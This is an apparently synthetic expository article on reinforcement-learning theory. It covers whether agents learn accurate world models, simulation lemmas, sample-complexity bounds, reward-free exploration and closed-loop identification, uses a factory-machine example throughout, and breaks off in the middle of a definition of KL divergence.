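# Reinforcement-Learning Theory and Whether Agents Learn Accurate Models of Their Environment

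## Background: agents, environments and what counts as an accurate model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, gets better at a task by trying actions and observing the results. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many steps, the agent shifts towards behaviour that collects more reward. The method has produced programs that play Go and video games better than any human. An agent that improves must have learned something about its environment. This could be a full account of what each action does, or little more than a habit of repeating rewarded actions. The difference may never be visible while the task stays the same, but it matters when the rewards change or when someone wants to know what would happen if the agent acted differently.

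### A machine with three states

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition function P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a factory machine is working, jammed or leaking. While it works, the agent can run it slow or fast. Running it fast earns more but sometimes breaks it, and a repair takes one step.

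| State | Action | Reward | P(working) | P(jammed) | P(leaking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | run slow | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Working | run fast | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Jammed | repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaking | repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, for instance "always run fast". Comparing policies means adding up the rewards each one earns over time, usually after multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read γ as a survival rate, with a chance of 1−γ that everything ends at the next step. The machine will have γ = 0.8, so the agent in effect looks 1/(1−γ) = 5 steps ahead, a figure called the effective horizon.

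The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards from state s under a given policy. For "always slow" it is a plain geometric series, 2 + 0.8·2 + 0.64·2 + …, which comes to 10. Fast running branches at every step, and summing over all the branches would be hopeless. The Bellman equation avoids the sum by relating each state's value to the values of the states that can follow it:

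V(s) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), where a is the action that the policy takes in s.

A broken machine earns nothing now and works at the next step, so V(broken) = 0.8·V(working). For "always fast", this gives V(working) = 3 + 0.8·[0.75·V(working) + 0.25·0.8·V(working)], or 3 + 0.76·V(working). A working machine is therefore worth 12.5 and a broken one 10, so running fast is better even with the breakdowns. A second kind of value function, Q(s,a), gives the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. Running slow once and then always fast has Q = 2 + 0.8·12.5 = 12, which is below 12.5, so the agent cannot gain by deviating from the fast policy.

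### Learning with a model and without one

An agent that had the table would only need to solve these equations. Reinforcement learning is for agents that don't have the table and can only act and observe what happens.

Model-based learning estimates the table and then plans with the estimate. When there are few states, counting is enough. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probability of s′ after action a in state s as the share of past trials of a in s that led to s′. If 100 fast runs leave the machine working 78 times, jammed 17 times and leaking 5 times, the estimates are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. They approach the true probabilities as trials of that action accumulate. In larger environments, a neural network trained to predict the next state replaces the counts.

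Model-free learning skips the table. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, keeps one running estimate of Q for each state and action. After each step it moves the estimate by a fraction η of the gap between what it predicted and what came:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)], with the maximum over the next actions a′.

For the machine, these estimates settle at 12.5 for running fast, 12 for running slow and 10 for either repair. They don't include the chance of a jam. Luo and colleagues point out that a learned model can evaluate any policy, while a value function applies to only one.

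The Q-values still carry some information about the machine. Anyone who knows the rewards and γ can put 12.5 and 10 back into the Bellman equation, 12.5 = 3 + 0.8·(12.5 − 2.5p), and find that the chance p that fast running breaks the machine is 0.25. They cannot work out the split between jams and leaks, because both states have the same value. So an agent with no explicit model, meaning no separate component that predicts the next state, can still have an implicit one, which may be partial.

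Such a model is harder to find in a neural network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) observe in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the designers of model-based systems decide where the model sits, so its location is known. They also cite evidence that model-free agents trained to navigate developed internal maps that no designer put there.

### The dispute over internal models

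Researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a model at all. Early mobile robots such as Shakey, built in the late 1960s, constructed a geometric model of the room, planned a path inside the model and then moved, all very slowly. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) proposed that robots should consult their sensors continuously instead, under the slogan "The world is its own best model." Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's group, collected soda cans while keeping no information for longer than three seconds. Its arm started when the wheels stopped turning, without any signal from the part that steered Herbert towards the can, and its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Herbert seemed to onlookers to plan paths and build maps, although it did neither.

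The slogan overstates Brooks's position. He rejected the idea of a complete, central model, which he thought was impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action. But he said that people misread him if they thought he allowed no representation of the world, and he described with approval another robot, Toto, that built a map of landmarks and used it to navigate.

Others disagree with Brooks and hold that general competence needs an internal model, since a habit that serves one goal will fail for another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) present *General agents contain world models* as a formal answer to him. They prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals encodes its environment's transition function in its policy. The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The theorem concerns agents with many goals, while Herbert had only one job. Brooks was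 also arguing about what engineers should build in, whereas the theorem is about what one could calculate from the agent's choices. A robot with no map in its circuits might still make choices from which someone could work out a map.

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the term "world model" has a fairly precise meaning in model-based reinforcement learning, where it refers to a learned transition model together with a reward predictor, but it has no agreed meaning outside that field. Some researchers apply it to video generators that take no actions as input. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robot manipulation, contrasts NVIDIA's definition, which centres on generating video, with a line of research on models that predict how actions affect a compressed internal state. Li and colleagues require only that a network represent the current state of the world,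 whether or not it can predict what an action would do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) probably uses the term most broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. From here on, a world model is anything in an agent, or derivable from it, that predicts how the environment responds to actions. This definition excludes video generators with no action input, and it treats an internal map of the current state as at most one part of a world model.

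### Four standards of accuracy

Researchers who call a learned model accurate may mean any of four things:

1. Transition accuracy: for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are close to the true ones.
2. On-policy accuracy: the model's predictions are right in the situations that the agent's own policy brings about, whatever the model contains about the rest.
3. Value accuracy: the value of a policy, calculated in the model, equals its value in the environment.
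4. Accuracy up to relabelling: where the agent receives only images or other observations, its internal (latent) states match the environment's states one to one and change as those do, though under different names.

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how close two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for individual outcomes. For the counts above, it is (0.03 + 0.03 + 0)/2 = 0.03.

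Transition accuracy is the most demanding of the first three, since an error bound for every state and action also covers those that any one policy visits. A model that is accurate where one policy goes can still be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose the agent tries each speed once and then always uses the speed its counts favour. The fast run ends in a fault one time in four. If that fault is a jam, the agent has seen one jam in one trial and estimates the probability of a jam as 1. In this model a fast run is worth 3 + 0.8·8 = 9.4, against 10 for running slow, so the agent runs slow for ever. From then on it correctly predicts the outcomes of its own runs, and the value of 10 that it calculates for its policy is also correct. However, its entry for fast running is off by a total variation distance of 0.8, and it forgoes a fifth of the reward it could have had.

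Models are nevertheless usually trained for on-policy accuracy. As Luo and colleagues note, the ordinary training objective averages the prediction error over data that some policy collected, while the largest error over all states and actions is hard to reduce or even assess. If an older policy collected the data, a low average error does not guarantee on-policy accuracy for the agent's current policy either.

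Value accuracy can hold when both of the others fail. Suppose a model swaps the probabilities of the two faults, putting jams at 0.05 and leaks at 0.20. Its forecasts of what will break under the fast policy are wrong by a distance of 0.15. Yet jams and leaks have equal value, so every policy has exactly its true value in this model, a property that researchers call value equivalence. An agent planning with the model picks the best policy and earns the maximum. If each leak repair then starts to cost 4, the true value of always running fast drops to 11.8, which is still better than the 10 for running slow. In the model it drops to 9.8, so the agent switches to the worse policy. The agent's earlier rewards would not have revealed the model's error. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) makes the same criticism of current practice: reward measures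 whether the whole agent succeeds, but doesn't show whether its model follows the environment's dynamics.

A model with nearly correct transition probabilities can also give badly wrong values. If, in the example, γ is 0.99 and some breakdowns are permanent, slow running is worth 2/0.01 = 200, because it never actually breaks the machine. Under a model that gives slow running a 1-in-100 chance of permanent breakdown at each step, it is worth only about 100, even though the model's transition probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the true ones. How accurate the transition probabilities need to be depends on the effective horizon.

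Accuracy up to relabelling matters when the agent watches the machine through a camera. Its network might assign code A to working machines, B to leaking ones and C to jammed ones, and predict that running a machine fast leads from A to A, B and C with probabilities 0.75, 0.05 and 0.20. This model is accurate, although its states have different names from those in the table. If the network instead assigned B to jammed machines and C to leaking ones, the same three probabilities would be wrong. The relabelling used to judge the model must therefore match the codes the network assigns to its observations.

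Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state the requirement exactly for environments without randomness. Let r(s) be the code that the network assigns to state s, f the true transition and f̂ the learned one. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions. First, f̂(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a)) for every state and action, so encoding a state and then predicting gives the same result as letting the world move and then encoding. Second, no two states share a code. A network that gave jams and leaks a single code, "broken", could predict that code with its correct probability, 0.25, and get every value right under the original rewards, but it couldn't distinguish the two faults.

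### Three questions about learning

Each of these standards raises three questions: whether the data could determine the model, whether the agent's estimate reaches it, and how fast. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

The first question is identifiability, which concerns only the data. A log of slow runs, however long, contains no information about fast ones. Similarly, if the agent sees only a warning lamp that lights for either fault, jams and leaks look the same and end the same way. Every way of splitting the 0.25 between them then fits the observations equally well, no matter how much more data of the same kind the agent collects.

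Convergence also depends on which actions the agent takes. The agent that settled on slow running could have gathered enough data to identify the machine completely, but never did. A common remedy is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Murphy notes that this rule keeps an agent exploring every combination of state and action. For the machine, that is enough to make the counts converge on the true table.

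Sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. After n fast runs, the typical error in the estimated breakdown rate is √(0.25·0.75/n), which is about 0.043 for 100 runs and 0.0043 for 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Making a good decision can take far less data than learning a good model. Fast running is better than slow as long as it breaks the machine less than 62.5% of the time, and twenty trials are enough to establish almost beyond doubt that it does. Estimating the 0.05 chance of a leak to within a tenth of its value takes about 1,900 trials.

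## How much data and accuracy good planning requires

An agent that plans with a learned model chooses the policy with the highest value in the model. How well that policy does in the environment depends on how far the model's values are from the true ones. In the example of the machine with permanent breakdowns, the model's probabilities were off by only 0.01, but its value for slow running was off by half. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on such errors in value.

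### From transition errors to value errors

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the lemma for an agent that builds its model state by state while it explores. They needed to know how often the agent must visit a state before it can rely on its estimates there. If every transition probability and reward in the model is within α of its true value, and α is on the order of (ε/(NTG))², then the value of every policy in the model is within ε of its true value. N is the number of states, T is the number of steps over which rewards still matter, and G is the maximum total reward over T steps.

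Their proof sorts the possible paths of T steps into two groups. Some paths include a transition whose probability is below a small threshold β. At most N such transitions lead out of any state, so the chance that a path includes one is at most βNT, and these paths contribute little to the value. On all other paths every transition has a probability above β. An error of α then changes each probability by a factor of at most 1 ± α/β, and over T steps these factors multiply to something still close to 1. Setting β = √α keeps both effects small. (The agent in the paper may never complete its model. It stops exploring once the states it knows well are enough for a near-optimal policy.)

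Later versions of the lemma measure the error by the distance between whole next-state distributions. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ). If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its next-state distributions by at most ε_T in L1 distance (twice the total variation distance), then for every policy and every state

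|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), where V̂ is the value in the model.

The second term comes from errors that accumulate over steps. At each step, the model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong states. Two states differ in value by at most 1/(1−γ), so this changes the value by at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The rest of the probability goes to the right states, where the same error can occur at the next step, discounted by γ. Summing over all steps multiplies the bound by 1/(1−γ).

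With γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.02, each step can add at most 0.99·0.01·100 = 0.99 to the error, so the bound on the total error is 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof counts some of the error more than once. It lets the model misdirect a fresh hundredth of the whole probability at every step, so that after 200 steps the model has misdirected twice as much probability as there is. But probability that has already gone astray can't go astray again. They therefore follow the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the model and the environment still place on the same states. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t, which in the example is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. Where the two overlap, only the error in the rewards counts. Elsewhere the worst case is a reward of 1 in one of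 them and 0 in the other. Summing over time gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

In the example this is 100 − 1/0.0199, or about 49.75, half of the old figure.

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible, using an environment with two states, each of which leads only to itself. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. The model is correct except that it moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability ε_T/2, and its error equals the bound. The model with permanent breakdowns is the same construction with a reward of 2 instead of 1, so its error is twice 49.75.

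With exact rewards, the tight bound on the error in value, as a share of the largest possible value, is γτ/(1−γ+γτ), where τ = ε_T/2 is the total variation error per step. The bound reaches one half when γτ = 1−γ, which means the model gets a transition wrong about once per effective horizon. When γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of the largest possible value requires τ to be about 0.0001.

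Choosing a policy is riskier than evaluating one. The model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one that the planner picks, so the loss can be as much as twice the value error. In the example that allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100. (Lobel and Parr show that the bound for a fixed policy is tight, but not the doubled one.)

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that better guarantees must come from changing what the model is trained to get right, not from sharper analysis. That is correct for worst cases, but sharper analysis could still help in environments less extreme than the two-state one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares simulating H steps and then judging the result with predicting the value directly. The error bound for simulation grows in proportion to H, up to a ceiling,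 while the bound for direct prediction does not have this factor of H. Part of the difficulty moves to the direct predictor, though, because it must already be accurate about what will happen over H steps.

### Accuracy is sufficient but not necessary

The simulation lemma guarantees that a model with accurate transitions gives accurate values, but a model may also give accurate values when its transitions are very inaccurate. This is true even though the bound is tight, because tightness means only that some model with a given transition error has values as inaccurate as the bound allows.

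An exact form of the lemma, which Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, derives in three lines of algebra, makes the reason visible:

Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V.

Here V is the policy's true value function, and P and P̂ are the true and estimated transition probabilities. For each state and action, (P − P̂)V is the difference between the true average value of the next state and the model's average. The inverse matrix adds up these differences, with discounting, over all future steps of following the policy in the model. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities therefore matter only as far as they change the average value of the next state.

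The factory model that swapped jams and leaks still got the average right because the two faults had the same value. If each leak repair costs 4, the model's 0.15 overestimate of the probability of a leak lowers the average by 0.15·4 = 0.6 at every fast run. Over the discounted future, this makes the model undervalue the fast policy by 2.

A model can also be useful when it is inaccurate. Robots trained in simulators often fail in reality because the simulator doesn't match the real world. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proposes taking only exploratory policies from the simulator and letting the robot learn the task from real data. The paper proves that this works with a polynomial number of real samples in low-rank MDPs, where transition probabilities depend on states and actions through a small number of features. Transferring the simulator's best policy directly, or learning without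 a simulator, can take exponentially more real samples.

### Planning on counted frequencies

The amount of data planning needs is simplest to study when the learner doesn't have to explore. Instead, it can query a sampler for any state and action, any number of times, and each query returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. The learner counts the outcomes, uses their frequencies as the transition function, and plans. The goal is an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose value is within ε of the best possible from every state.

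One approach, based on the simulation lemma, is to estimate every next-state distribution to within (1−γ)²ε in L1 distance. Jamieson calculates that this takes about |S|²|A|/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (This and the rates below leave out constants and logarithms.) There are |S||A| distributions to estimate, each over |S| possible next states, and the number of samples needed for each is proportional to |S|.

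Planning needs far fewer. The minimax rate, which is the best that any algorithm can guarantee across all environments of a given size, is

|S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²).

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, proved that plain counting achieves this rate with any sufficiently accurate planner. Before that, the only method proven to achieve the rate at comparably small sample sizes was model-free, and the known guarantees for counting required more data. Agarwal and colleagues attribute that gap to the earlier analyses rather than to any weakness in learning a model. Their proof covers ε up to 1/√(1−γ). Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the rate for every meaningful ε, up to 1/(1−γ). One of their two methods adds small random amounts to the rewards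 before planning so that no two policies are nearly tied in the model.

In an environment with a million states and ten actions, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, values can reach 10, so the policy may fall short of optimal by at most a tenth of the maximum value. The rate gives 10⁷/0.001 = 10¹⁰ samples, while the transition table has 10¹³ entries. The true gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the logarithm would raise the number of samples about twentyfold at 95% confidence and the theorem leaves its constant unspecified, but the gap widens as the number of states grows.

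Ten billion samples provide 1,000 for each state-action pair. If an action can lead to any of the million states with equal probability, 1,000 samples reach at most 1,000 of them, and the estimate assigns the rest a probability of zero. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is then at least 0.999, out of a maximum of 1. The model's transition probabilities are almost as inaccurate as possible, yet planning with it yields a near-optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their result covers sample sizes too small to approximate the transition probabilities meaningfully.

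This depends on how many states each action can lead to. If it is at most ten, 1,000 samples are enough to estimate the action's distribution to within about 0.05 on average, so the model is fairly accurate. The |S|² figure describes the worst case, and many real environments are closer to the factory machine, where an action has two or three possible outcomes.

The idea that planning doesn't need an accurate model is more than twenty years older than the sharp rate. Kearns and Singh showed this in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms*, where they set out to settle an argument between supporters of model-free and model-based learning. They agreed with the model-free side that learning an accurate model takes much more experience than learning a good policy, but showed that an inaccurate model is enough for planning. For a fixed accuracy and discount factor,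 both approaches need only about N log N transitions in an environment of N states. The resulting model, which they called a "terrible approximation", has around log N non-zero entries for each state and action.

### Why an average is easier to learn than a distribution

The planner uses the transition probabilities only to calculate averages such as ΣP(s′|s,a)V(s′). With 1,000 samples and values between 0 and 10, the standard error of such an average is at most 5/√1000, or about 0.16, however many next states there are. The estimate is therefore good enough even though most of the million states never appear in the sample. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people can estimate a country's average income without recording most of the incomes people have.

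Jamieson turns this into a comparison of rates. Let V* be the value function of the best policy. It is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, applies directly. With N samples of each state and action, every average of V* is off by at most about

(1/(1−γ))·√(2 log(2|S||A|/δ)/N),

except with probability δ. The number of states enters only through a logarithm. For the whole distribution, the L1 error equals the largest error in the average of any function that assigns +1 or −1 to each next state. There are 2^|S| such functions, and the estimate must be right for all of them at once. The logarithm of their number is proportional to |S|, and this is where the extra factor of |S| comes from.

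Proving that the chosen policy is good is harder, because the learner picks it using the same samples that produced the model. Its value function therefore depends on those samples, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it. The usual workaround adds factors of the horizon to the bound. Agarwal and colleagues avoid these by analysing auxiliary models in which the agent can't leave one chosen state. The values in such a model don't depend on the samples drawn at that state, so the proof can treat them as fixed there. Hoeffding's inequality alone would give an exponent of 4 on the horizon. The exponent is 3 because the proof uses the variance of the next state's value, which over a long run is on average much smaller than the range of possible values would allow.

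The low rate thus guarantees accurate value estimates for one reward function and the policies that matter in optimising it, but not accuracy in the rest of the transition function.

### When the reward comes later

A model is most useful when it serves more than one purpose. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must be ready for any reward function. The agent first explores in episodes of H steps without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must produce an ε-optimal policy from the data it already has. It has no sampler, so it must reach a state before it can learn what happens there.

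Jin and colleagues proved that preparing for every possible reward takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, where S and A are now the numbers of states and actions. When the agent knows the reward beforehand, SAH²/ε² is enough. With a million states, preparing for every reward therefore requires a million times as much data.

For example, suppose that two actions lead to four end states, the first with probabilities 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24, and the second with 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24. If end states 1 and 2 give a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the first action is better, at 0.52 against 0.50. If end states 1 and 3 give the reward instead, the second is better by the same margin. With rewards like these, an action's value is the probability of reaching a rewarded state. An agent that must estimate these values for every possible reward has to get the probability of every set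 of end states approximately right, which means that the total variation distance between its estimated distribution and the true one must be small.

The lower bound uses a larger version of this environment, in which every action leads to one of 2n end states with nearly equal probabilities. Jin and colleagues could not deduce directly that an agent with good policies for all rewards must have estimated these probabilities, so they showed that an outsider could use its policies for exponentially many rewards to identify the true distribution among exponentially many candidates. The agent's data must therefore contain information proportional to n for every action, which takes about nA/ε² episodes to collect. The full construction places n copies of this choice at the ends of a branching path. The copies share their end states, and the agent can choose which copy to reach. A reward can require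 a good policy to visit any particular copy and choose well there, so the agent must learn all n copies. This takes about n²A/ε² episodes, where n is proportional to S.

In many problems the transition probabilities also change from one step of the episode to the next. For these, *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raised the lower bound to S²AH³/ε², which matches the best existing algorithm up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's hard example, the agent can wait at the start of the path, and the probabilities depend on when it leaves. A reward can force it to leave at a particular step, so the agent must learn roughly H times as many distributions.

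The powers of H depend on details of the setting. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and Ji (2020) assumed that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and that the total reward is at most 1. Their algorithm needed only S²A/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the factor of S² remained but the horizon appeared only in the logarithms.

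The second factor of S largely disappears if the agent has to prepare only for rewards on a list drawn up beforehand, a setting that researchers call reward-agnostic exploration. Kearns and Singh had already found that, in their sampling model, preparing for a list of L rewards increases the data required by only a factor of log L. This factor is small if L is polynomial in S, A and H. If L is exponential in S, log L is proportional to S, which is another way to see where the second factor of S comes from.

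For transition probabilities that vary by step, the rates in Ridel and Cohen's comparison are as follows.

| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Leading term, in episodes |
|---|---|
| One, known in advance | SAH³/ε² |
| A preset list of polynomial length | SAH³/ε² |
| Any reward | S²AH³/ε² |

The middle row needs a caveat, because the known guarantee still grows with S² for large environments at ordinary accuracies. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm for preset lists requires about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes. The second term grows more slowly as ε shrinks, but it is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(SH). With a million states and ten steps, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁷. A 2024 algorithm by Li, Yan, Chen and Fan had the same leading term, but its second term was so large that, with ten actions, ε would have to be below 10⁻²⁴. Nobody has shown that the growth with S² is unavoidable,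 and Ridel and Cohen describe a remaining gap between their result and the best lower bound for these larger values of ε.

### States that are hard to reach

The extra factor of S gives the agent a model it can reuse. Jin and colleagues prove that the value calculated in the model from the start of an episode is within ε of the true value for every policy and every reward function at once. The agent can therefore switch goals or try many reward functions without collecting more data.

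This is a very strong form of value accuracy, but it is still not transition accuracy for every state and action. Some states are hard to reach under any policy. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the best policy for reaching a certain state succeeds once in a million episodes. An agent that explores for 100,000 episodes will probably never see that state, and without data, its model's transition estimates there would be guesses.

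The guarantee still holds because such states hardly affect the value of any policy. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and the remaining reward from any of them is at most H. Ignoring them all therefore changes a policy's value by at most SH·H·ε/(2SH²) = ε/2. With 1,000 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is one in two million.

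Zhang and colleagues consider a trap that the agent enters with a tiny probability at each step and cannot leave until the episode ends. Because the agent stays there, the expected number of visits is fairly large, even though most datasets contain none. A method that needs data in proportion to expected visits would therefore need a great many episodes. Their algorithm avoids this by using the fact that total reward in their setting is at most 1, so ignoring the trap reduces expected reward by at most the chance of entering it.

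All of these guarantees apply only to episodes that begin where the training episodes began. If someone later places the agent in a state it could hardly ever reach on its own, the model may be completely wrong there. In the factory, such a state could be a fault that occurs once in ten million runs. The model's predictions of what a repair does after that fault could be useless, and this would have no measurable effect on the value of any policy that starts from a working machine. A learner with a sampler can avoid this problem by requesting the rare state directly.

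### From tables to neural networks

These bounds mostly describe agents that keep a separate entry for every state and action, so nothing they learn about one state helps with another. Kearns and Singh warned in 2002 that their results assumed an agent that sees the true state, in an environment small enough for such a table. Ridel and Cohen still consider only tables. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ forms. If each counted as a state, the minimax rate would require far more data than an agent could ever collect from a camera. Neural networks can learn from cameras because few of those images ever occur and similar images tend to lead to similar outcomes. The rates therefore can't predict how much data a network needs.

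A theory for networks has to replace the table with assumptions about similarity. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a simulation lemma for environments without randomness in which small differences have limited effects. Let L_f, L_r and L_π be the largest factors by which the dynamics, the reward and the policy can magnify a small difference in their inputs. If the learned dynamics are off by at most ε_dyn, the resulting error in value is at most

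γL_r(1+L_π)ε_dyn / ((1−γ)(1−γL_f(1+L_π))).

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but the lemma requires γL_f(1+L_π) to be below 1, which is a strict condition when the horizon is long. With γ = 0.99 and dynamics that preserve differences exactly (L_f = 1), a change in the state may change the policy's action by only about a hundredth as much. A walking robot would probably violate this, because its stumbles grow quickly unless it reacts strongly. Even where the condition holds, the bound can be loose. With γ still at 0.99, L_f = 0.9, L_π = 0.1 and L_r = 1, an error of 0.001 per predicted state allows a value error of about 5.5.

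The lower bounds transfer better to neural networks. They hold for every algorithm, including one that trains a network, so no architecture can beat them across the whole family of environments used in the proofs. A network can do better only in environments with regularities it is suited to pick up. If an environment had a million unrelated states, a network would need as much data as a table to prepare for every possible reward.

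The examples of good planning with bad models also apply to neural networks, since a network can represent a small table. They disprove the general claim that an agent must have an accurate transition function to plan well for one reward, but they don't show that trained networks have inaccurate ones. A network trained to predict the next image may learn much more about the dynamics than its task requires, and finding out whether it did requires measurements on that network.

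## What an agent's model converges to when its own actions choose the data

The learners in the previous section could query a sampler or explore before any reward counted, but most agents have to earn reward while they learn. Their estimates determine their actions, which determine what data they get next. The simplest agent of this kind fits a model to everything it has seen, follows the policy that is best under that model, and refits as new data arrive. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence because the agent acts as if its estimate were certain.

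### Closed-loop identification

Suppose the agent has a set of candidate transition functions P_θ, one of which is true, and always adopts the candidate that makes its data most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth, and the average reward to the best possible, if every two candidates θ and θ′ satisfy

P_θ(·|s,a) ≠ P_θ′(·|s,a) for every state s and action a.

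This condition requires every action to help distinguish between any two candidate models. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* that it is restrictive. It fails even in the two-armed bandit, a problem with no states in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two actions with unknown success rates.

Suppose an agent facing a two-action bandit starts with even odds on two candidate models. Action A succeeds with probability 0.6 under both. Action B succeeds with probability 0.8 under the true model and 0.4 under its rival. Each success with B doubles the odds in favour of the true model (0.8/0.4), and each failure cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6). If the agent starts with B and fails, which happens one time in five, the odds become three to one in favour of the rival. A is the better action under the rival,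 so the agent switches to A. A's success rate is the same under both models, so further results can't change the odds. Like the factory agent that gave up fast running after one jam, the agent keeps choosing A for ever and loses a quarter of the reward it could have had. Including cases where later failures put the rival ahead, an agent that starts with B has a 46% chance of getting stuck.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, established what remains true without Mandl's condition. When the set of candidates is finite and contains the truth, the estimate converges to some θ* with

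P_θ*(s′|s,π*(s)) = P(s′|s,π*(s)) for all s and s′,

where π* is the policy that θ* recommends. This is closed-loop identification: the agent learns how the environment behaves under the policy it settles on. The result guarantees on-policy accuracy, and nothing more. The rival in the bandit satisfies the equation, since it recommends A and is right about A. (In *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1982), the same pair went on to study countably many states and infinite sets of candidates.)

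Economists and operations researchers call this problem incomplete learning. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) describes an electricity company that estimates how customers respond to prices and then charges whatever price looks best. Its prices may vary too little to reveal the demand curve, and the estimates can then converge to wrong values. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an online retailer's agent bids for advertising. Once the agent plans to bid nothing, it gets no more information about clicks.

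Certainty equivalence doesn't always fail. The same paper cites a result by den Boer and Zwart for sellers with limited stock over repeated seasons. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so a seller who only aims to charge the best price still tries many prices, and a slightly modified form of certainty equivalence learns the demand. The retailer's agent benefits in the same way as long as its bids switch on and off with stock and time.

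### The linear case

Engineers often work with continuous quantities. Let x be a furnace's deviation from its target temperature, and suppose that it changes according to x′ = ax + bu + noise, where u is the agent's control and a and b are unknown. If the agent always applies u = Lx with the same L, then

x′ = (a + bL)x + noise,

and the data reveal only the sum a + bL, however many there are. If L is −1 and the sum is 0.4, then a = 0.9 with b = 0.5 fits perfectly, but so does a = 1.2 with b = 0.8. With several quantities, a and b become matrices A and B, and a fixed feedback matrix L reveals only A + BL.

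Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, call a wrong estimate unfalsifiable if the feedback that would be optimal under it produces exactly the behaviour it predicts. An agent that reaches such an estimate may keep it and continue to use suboptimal feedback. However, they prove that these estimates form a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane, so a small random disturbance almost surely moves the agent out of it.

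### Random exploration

Occasional random actions, which would have freed the factory agent from slow running, also work in the bandit. Each trial of B shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth by 0.8·ln 2 − 0.2·ln 3, or about 0.33, on average. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two candidates' predictions for B. In general,

KL(p,q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

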